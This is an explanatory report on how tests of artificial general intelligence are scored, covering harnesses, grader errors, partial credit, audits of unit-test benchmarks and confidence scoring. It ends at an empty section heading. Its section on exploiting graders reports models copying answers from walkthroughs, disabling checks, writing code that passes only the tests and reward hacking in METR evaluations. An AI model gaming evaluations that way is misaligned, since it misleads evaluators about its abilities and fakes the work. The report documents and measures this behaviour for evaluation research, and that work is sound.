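# Scoring Tests of Artificial General Intelligence: Metrics, Scoring Rules and Evidence of Progress

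## What a test run is and what its score is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that would match people across the whole range of mental work, unlike programs that do one thing well, such as play chess. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while the psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports both positions. Despite this disagreement, companies, non-profits and academic groups test AI systems for general intelligence and publish the results as numbers.

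Such scores can change quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, released a test made of small video games without instructions. The best AI system scored 0.5%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% under one test setup by the end of the year. The meaning of both scores depends on how the evaluators produced them.

### One run, from task to number

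The system under test in a run is the model together with the software, tools and instructions it runs with. A language model on its own only produces output from input. To play a game, it needs a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats a test of an agent, a model that acts over many steps, as a test of both model and harness. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the same position in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* because developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside, so an evaluator may be unable to separate the model from the rest. A result for the model alone would also provide little information about the product people use.

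The ARC Prize Foundation used a minimal harness for its first official results. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, the foundation gave every model the same five-sentence instruction, which told it that it was playing a game, should try to win, and should reply with its next action. On each later turn, the foundation also showed the model its full previous reply. The foundation called this testing without a harness, although a program still had to pass the screens and actions between the game and the model.

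A task is one problem, game or piece of work in a test. In ARC-AGI-3 each task is a game with several levels. On each turn the system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, which may be a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. The grid changes only when the system acts. Nobody tells the system what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to find out by trying.

The foundation tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games. Evaluators keep such tasks, called a held-out set, from developers and out of training data. If test tasks or their answers get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, a high score may reflect memory. The games still pass through a company's servers each time the foundation tests that company's model, so the foundation calls these games "semi-private" and reserves another 55 for its competition.

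An attempt, which Anthropic's engineers call a "trial", is one try by the system at one task. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, an attempt is a sequence of actions. Only actions that affect the game count towards the total, and the system can reason between them without limit. Testing one model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation stops an attempt when the system has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. Evaluators often repeat each task because a model can perform differently on each attempt. A run is all the attempts made under one fixed set of conditions. If the evaluator changes the harness or the budget, a new run begins.

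The grader then judges each attempt. A program can do this for ARC-AGI-3, because the game registers when a player completes a level. Most essays and research reports can't be graded this simply, so a person or another model has to grade them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes grading by a language model as common in automated evaluations.

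The scoring rule is the formula that turns the grader's judgments into a number. The simplest rule takes the share of attempts that succeeded. The ARC-AGI-3 rule compares the system's actions on each level with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and averages the results over all the games. This produces an aggregate score, one number computed from many tasks. Evaluators who distrust totals can instead publish a cognitive profile, which gives a separate score for each ability. Some scores are lengths of time rather than percentages. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

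### Ranking, tracking and claims of generality

Finally, someone draws a conclusion from the score. In psychology and education, where testing has a longer history, one school of thought treats validity as a property of the test. Another, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning, treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used. On this second view, an evaluator must first state the intended inference and the conditions under which it holds, because the same score may be good evidence for a modest conclusion and poor evidence for an ambitious one.

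NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted practices for automated benchmark evaluations that follow a similar order. It warns that such evaluations cannot serve every objective. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the steps. An evaluator defines the objective, chooses a benchmark, runs the evaluation, and then analyses and reports the results.

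Ranking systems is the least demanding use of a score. The evaluator has to test every system on the same tasks under the same conditions, with enough precision to trust the order, but the absolute value of the score hardly matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows why the conditions must match. In September 2026, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used the memory features OpenAI had built for it. A rival's result should be compared with the figure from the same kind of setup.

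To track change over time, an evaluator needs all of this and must also keep the test conditions the same and the tasks out of training data. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% at the March launch. The 99.9% score six months later reflects both a better model and a richer harness. The 62.7% result is a fairer comparison because, like the 0.2% score, it came from a minimal interface common to all providers, and it is still a very large rise.

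The claim that a system is generally intelligent is the hardest to support with a score, because it requires a definition of general intelligence and evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can use a short test to learn about abilities it doesn't cover. Researchers can't assume the same pattern in machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine may match a person's score on a bar exam or school test without being able to do the things that person could do. ARC Prize likewise declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games in ARC Prize's test have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike much of the real world.

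### What the main tests take general intelligence to be

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It formalizes this as expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and its skill at them ("proficiency").

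All three definitions exclude a chess computer that can do nothing else, but they differ on how much credit to give a system that has absorbed most of what people have written. Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Such a system would earn a good part of the marks available for those three. Chollet wants a test to control for that advantage, since a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A model could therefore improve a great deal by one definition and very little by another.

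Researchers also disagree about whether a measure of intelligence should refer to humans. Legg and Hutter set out to avoid any such reference. Their measure covers every environment a computer could in principle simulate, so nobody can calculate it exactly. They present it as a definition and leave the construction of a practical test to later work. Chollet considers a human frame of reference necessary, because the tasks that matter to people are the only range of tasks researchers can currently assess meaningfully. The tests now in use mostly follow Chollet on this point.

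### What a scoring rule should do

Legg and Hutter listed what a good intelligence test needs, as did Chollet, and much of both lists applies to the scoring rule. Above all, the rule should reward the ability that the designers want to measure. ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game. If the score only counted completed games, a program that pressed every key in every order until something worked would get full marks. The foundation also counts actions, so that strategy lowers the score.

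Developers have strong reasons to raise their scores, and some ways of doing so don't improve the ability being tested. To demonstrate one, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 of its public games by replaying the moves of human players. The foundation does not put public-game scores on its official leaderboard. No scoring formula could have detected the replay program, because its moves are as efficient as the human moves it copies. Preventing inflated scores therefore depends on the choice of tasks as much as on the formula. Outsiders cannot inspect held-out tasks, so Burnell and colleagues would have an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results.

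A useful scoring rule separates better systems from worse ones, so their scores shouldn't bunch near the minimum or maximum. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Over 55 games, a gap of 0.4 percentage points is about a fifth of the credit for a single game, so a few lucky moves could easily change the ranking. Six months later, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The results ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. With the memory features the test was saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

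Most definitions of AGI refer to human ability, so the score should also permit a comparison with people. For this comparison, Burnell and colleagues recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Chollet argues that the test should assume only knowledge that people and machines share, and should require no more practice than a person could get. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each ARC-AGI-3 game and kept only games that at least two of them finished. Ten people are enough to show that a game is humanly possible, but they give at best a rough picture of how human performance varies.

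Lastly, evaluators should report a score with its uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues name the main sources as poor tasks, the randomness of the systems, and weak construct validity, which means that a test doesn't adequately measure the ability it is meant to measure. Repetition and statistics can address some of this uncertainty. For example, NIST researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks, which let them estimate the difficulty of individual questions and identify the sources of variation in scores. Repeating an unsuitable test can make its score more precise, but it does not improve the test's construct validity.

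### Two systems with the same average

A scoring rule can hide a lot even when the grader judges every attempt correctly. In an invented example, two systems, A and B, each make five attempts at each of four tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | All attempts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| System B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 20 | 55% |

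The two systems have the same average score, but nearly everyone choosing between them would prefer one to the other. System A never failed at the first two tasks and almost always failed at the other two. System B wasn't reliable at any task, but it succeeded at least once on all four, while A did so on three. Someone who needs the first task done without supervision will prefer A. Someone who can easily check the results and throw away the failures will prefer B.

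A system can also make progress without changing its average. If a later version of A had B's row of results, it would have gained some ability at the fourth task and lost its reliability at the first two, but its score would still be 55%. And if the four tasks represented four different mental abilities, readers couldn't tell from the average that A had shown no sign of one of them, which is the fact that matters most to a claim of general intelligence.

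## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Before an evaluator can average the results, a grader has to decide which attempts succeeded. The grader may accept a failed attempt (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative). How often each error occurs depends largely on how much of the attempt the grader examines.

### Kinds of grader

An exact-match grader passes an attempt if the system's final answer is identical to a stored correct answer. It works well for questions with one short answer, such as a multiple-choice letter. It is cheap to run and consistent, but it may fail "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". It also doesn't check how the system got the answer. In Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, the system has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. NIST identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with material from the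 internet, including one in which it copied the flag from a published walkthrough. A grader that checks only the flag would pass a copied flag as if the system had solved the challenge itself.

Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare its behaviour with the intended behaviour. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of AI programming, grades attempts this way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each of the 500 problems comes from a real open-source project, and the system sees the problem description and the old code but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Others should pass before and after the repair, to check that it hasn't damaged anything else. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. Unit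 tests can reject good code if they check for details that the description left out, and they can accept bad code if they never run the faulty part.

When a task changes something outside the conversation, the grader can inspect the final state of the environment. If the task is to move a meeting to Tuesday, a program checks the calendar and ignores the system's claim to have moved it. The ARC-AGI-3 games are graded this way too. Such a grader accepts any route to the goal, including routes the designers never thought of. But it can miss damage it does not check for, such as another meeting the system deleted along the way.

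An expert usually has to judge essays, designs and research plans, and can mark them against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. The result is a total score or a pass above some cutoff. Experts can recognise a good answer that nobody foresaw, but they are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and a rubric may leave out something important. For some work there is no real alternative to expert judgement. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new AI evaluations and asked its own researchers to score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

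Experts can also compare two pieces of work on the same task and choose the better one, without knowing who or what produced each. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, uses such comparisons to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons that one side wins. The experts don't have to agree on what a mark of seven out of ten means, and they can't favour or punish a piece of work because a machine made it. But a win rate depends on the opponent, so a system can beat a poor rival with work that no client would accept. Experts may also be swayed by polish or length.

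A language model can take the expert's place in both roles. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes preference evaluation, in which the model picks the best of several responses, from accuracy evaluation, in which it marks each response against a rubric or answer key. Model graders can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but they can also repeat the same mistake throughout, so a larger test doesn't make the error average out. Fiedler cites a benchmark on which model graders' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

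### Audits of unit tests

Recent audits found serious faults in unit tests, even though they look more objective than experts. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4% of these problems.

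The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited. A strong model had often failed these problems, so they were likely to have more bad tests than the rest. The figure comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination.

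OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The agents' review was therefore more lenient than the engineers' review, and neither could catch faults that the filter had missed.

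The best pass rate on these tasks had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the top system must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of these passes. The system could also have guessed the unstated details, or known them from the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

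Code that passes good tests may still be unwanted. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and METR did not tell them which changes were written by AI.

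The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50% on this scale. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the unit-test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, which the tests do not check. In other cases the change broke other code or did not solve the problem, so the passing test result was a false positive.

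The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models, because they had one try each, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after feedback. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, and newer models may do better. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. METR estimated that the maintainers' scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when it looked only at models that were state of the art when released.

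METR also checked for false negatives. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with this result, used a different standard. Its engineers judged whether the tests could reject working code, whereas METR's maintainers judged whether they would accept each change, and they could reject working code for other reasons. A grader's error rate therefore means little unless the evaluator has defined success.

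### Pass or fail, or partial credit

The maintainers in METR's study also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. The human changes averaged about 90%, although the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Many of the rejected human changes must therefore have been nearly acceptable, which a pass/fail score can't show.

Partial credit separates a near miss from an attempt that made no progress, and it can reveal differences between systems that all fail a hard task. But someone has to decide how much each part is worth. A program that does nine of its ten jobs may be nearly finished, or it may be useless because the tenth job was the difficult one. METR tried a more generous rule for the AI changes, passing any that the maintainers rated above 80% complete. The scores were still roughly half of the unit-test scores, so strictness about the last details can't explain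 most of the gap.

The choice matters even more for how progress looks over time. Suppose a task has ten steps, a system completes each step independently with probability p, and one error fails the task. The system then completes the task with probability p^10. A partial-credit score that gives a tenth of the marks for each correct step would average p.

| Success per step (p) | Average partial credit | Success on the whole task (p^10) |
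|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 90.4% |

A rise from 50% to 70% per step adds less than three points to the pass/fail score, while a slightly smaller rise from 80% to 99% adds almost 80. Someone who saw only the last column would think the system had suddenly learned the task.

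### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the idea as small models performing no better than chance at some task until, past a certain size or amount of computation, performance rises sharply. If this was right, nobody could predict from today's models what slightly larger ones could do.

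Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that the jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Many of the tasks required an exact match. A long arithmetic answer matches only if every digit is right, so scores on such problems behave much like scores on the ten-step task. When they rescored the same models' answers with a metric that gave partial credit, the jumps turned into gradual improvement.

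This can also happen on a task with only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple case in which a model's underlying score z rises steadily with its scale s, by the formula z = a log s + b. If the grader reports only whether z is above some threshold, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at one scale, although z itself doesn't jump there.

Later work found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve markedly once the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level.

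*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, both under exact match and under a continuous measure of the model's worst error on any part of the answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues searched a large collection of tests for jumps. Under their criterion, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as a jump.

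The metric explanation therefore accounts for some sudden abilities but not all. Even where it holds, the jump can matter in practice. A user who needs all ten steps of a task done gets almost nothing from a system that completes 70% of steps, and a great deal from one that completes 99%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that whether a jump is an illusion depends partly on what it means to master the task. Partial credit is better for forecasting because it shows improvement while the pass rate is still near zero, but the pass rate is closer to what a user would notice.

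### Correcting a score for grader error

If an evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, the score can be corrected. Two numbers are needed. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful attempts that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Then, on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

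Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and it passes 40% of attempts. The true success rate is (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 35%. Out of 100 attempts, about 35 succeeded, and the grader accepted 33 or 34 of those along with six or seven of the 65 failures.

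Statisticians have used this correction since 1978, originally to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. They show that grading errors raise a weak system's score, because it produces many failures that the grader can wrongly accept, and lower a strong system's score, because it produces many successes that the grader can wrongly reject. With the rates in the example, the two errors cancel out at a true success rate of 67%, and a system that truly succeeds 90% of the time would score only 86.5%. Lee and colleagues use a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, which would give a score of 30% to a system that got everything wrong.

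To estimate the two rates, people have to mark a sample of the answers the grader marked, and a small sample gives imprecise estimates. If the grader wrongly accepted 5 of 50 failed attempts, its false-positive rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. The corrected score in the example would then range from about 39% down to 25%, even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, that accounts for uncertainty from both this sample and the test itself.

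False positives distort a measured success rate most when successes are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. Even with a grader this accurate, if it accepted 5% of the pairs in a large collection, the corrected estimate of the share that were similar would be only about 2%. The study made this correction before drawing conclusions from 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that the model's error rates are the same throughout the collection.

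That assumption is especially risky in comparisons between systems, because one system's mistakes may be harder for a grader to spot than another's. Fiedler tested it with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Fiedler measured each grader by its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. On the biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which means it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

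Evaluators who correct for a grader's errors need human-marked answers from each system they compare, at least until they have shown that the grader's error rates are similar across those systems. Reusing error rates measured on one system's answers for another saves a lot of human marking, but in one of Fiedler's two subjects it produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one. In Fiedler's simulations, when the grader's accuracy differed enough between the two systems, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

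### Attempts that exploit the grader

The correction assumes that errors are accidental. A system that can run code or search the internet may find a way to pass without doing the task, and more capable systems may be better at finding one. NIST defines cheating in an evaluation by the evaluator's intent. A shortcut the evaluator didn't intend counts as cheating even if the model broke no explicit rule and couldn't have known the shortcut was unwelcome, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to measure.

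NIST separates two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets information that gives away the answer, as with the Cybench flags. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring. It may, for example, switch off the checks in a program or write code that works only for the test cases. In its own logs, NIST found that solution contamination produced successes in at least 0.3% of Cybench attempts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified attempts. The rates can be far higher when there is more incentive to cheat. NIST also reports an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

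NIST has several models read the record of each attempt and rate their confidence that it involved cheating. NIST found that the models did this more reliably when they also had the intended solution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods for detecting cheating on programming problems: extra hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a model grader. The model grader was highly effective in clear cases.

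The results in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) were less encouraging. One method picked out suspiciously high scores, and another used a model to read the attempts. Both raised many false alarms, so METR reviewed the flagged attempts by hand. On one set of attempts, the two methods together found five real cases of reward hacking, but only two of the five were flagged by both. Both methods may have missed other cases.

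An evaluator who finds attempts that exploit the grader still has to decide how to count them. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 50 succeed legitimately, 30 fail, and 20 satisfy the grader through an exploit. Counting the exploits as failures gives a score of 50%, excluding them gives 62.5% (50 out of 80), and counting them as successes gives 70%.

When a system exploits a loophole in a test, counting the attempt as a failure is fair to a user who wanted the work done, but it may underestimate what the system could have done without the loophole. Excluding such attempts could make the test easier, because exploits may be most common on the hardest tasks. Counting them as successes mostly measures how well the system finds loopholes.

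METR's standard practice is to count exploits as failures. This choice greatly affected the results when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. With exploits counted as failures, METR estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding exploits raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a much wider interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because several of the most informative long tasks had no usable attempts left. Counting exploits as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

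METR published all three figures and called none of them a robust measurement. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Reporting all the figures is sensible when they differ this much, because a single figure would have hidden how strongly the result depended on one decision about counting.

Closing the loophole and rerunning the test is better where possible. Scale AI did something similar after it caught models looking up benchmark answers online. It blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15%.

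## Scoring answers that state a confidence

A system that is unsure of an answer can guess, say it doesn't know, or answer and state how likely the answer is to be right. Most tests give zero for both a wrong guess and "I don't know". Other scoring rules give them different marks, and some also score the stated confidence.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess with some chance of success, even a 1-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday, has a better expected score than "I don't know", which always earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of marking, whatever a system believes about the correct answer. Of the ten influential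 benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, to pretraining and to benchmarks that reward guessing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't use patterns to work out a birthday it has hardly ever seen. Under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but developers compare models by their benchmark scores, and on most benchmarks a model that guesses will beat an otherwise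 identical one that abstains.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the argument published in Nature, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, but if each error subtracted a point, it would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy had come from abstaining more often.

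The example shows what accuracy scoring rewards, but neither version of the paper measures how much benchmark scores influenced developers' decisions. The claim that benchmarks cause hallucinations to persist therefore rests mainly on that incentive.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

An evaluator can remove the incentive by subtracting points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A system whose answer has probability q of being correct can expect:

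q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the system's confidence, q, exceeds the threshold, t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints it as 2. With 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the system should answer. With 70% confidence, it is −0.2, and the system should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive on a different scale.

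Some school and university entrance exams have used such penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues add that evaluators should state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric", and do this in the main benchmarks as well as in hallucination tests. A system can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models and a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the method lowered all four models' accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rubric stated, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, however, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of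 its two answers and never abstained, so that result shows only that a second try helps. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Replies to the argument

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that users would abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. This is a reason to doubt that companies will sell such a chatbot, but a weaker objection to the scoring rule, because an evaluator can set the threshold t to 0 when a guess does no harm. Kalai and colleagues do concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that always states one is less like ordinary use.

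Another criticism concerns the theory's account of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The later papers use a more general set of errors, and the scoring argument doesn't depend on the framework because it requires only a grader that marks answers right or wrong.

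It was also unclear whether one model could learn to follow different thresholds. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model made about as many errors whatever threshold the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the training method, which compared several responses to each question and rescaled their rewards. When the responses earned only two different rewards, rescaling removed the effect of the penalty's size, so an error changed the model in the same way at a threshold of 0.1 as at 0.9.

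They removed this step and kept the largest penalties from dominating training. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but at 0.9 its accuracy was well below the 90% requested.

### Proper scoring rules

A threshold reveals only whether a system's confidence is above or below t. To score the confidence itself, an evaluator needs to ask for a probability and use a rule that rewards reporting it honestly. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one.

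A rule that penalizes the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rewards exaggeration. If a system is 60% sure and says so, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it states 100% instead, its expected penalty falls to 0.40.

The Brier score squares the distance, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the system reports q, the expected score is:

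p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p. The second derivative is 2, so this point is the unique minimum and the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected score also equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even when the report is honest.

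The logarithmic score is ln q if the answer is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, and higher scores are better. Its expected value, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also greatest at q = p. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a system assigns a probability of 1% to something that then happens, its Brier score is 0.98 and its logarithmic score is −4.6. At 0.1% the Brier score barely changes, while the logarithmic score drops to −6.9, and at 0% it is minus infinity. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a forecasting test, therefore treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, comes from the same rule.

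The Brier score is closely related to the threshold penalty. One version of the penalty gives 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold. If the system answers whenever its stated confidence is above t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 + c − B)/2, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and B is the Brier score. This average rewards both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small model with a reward of this kind.

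### Calibration and accuracy

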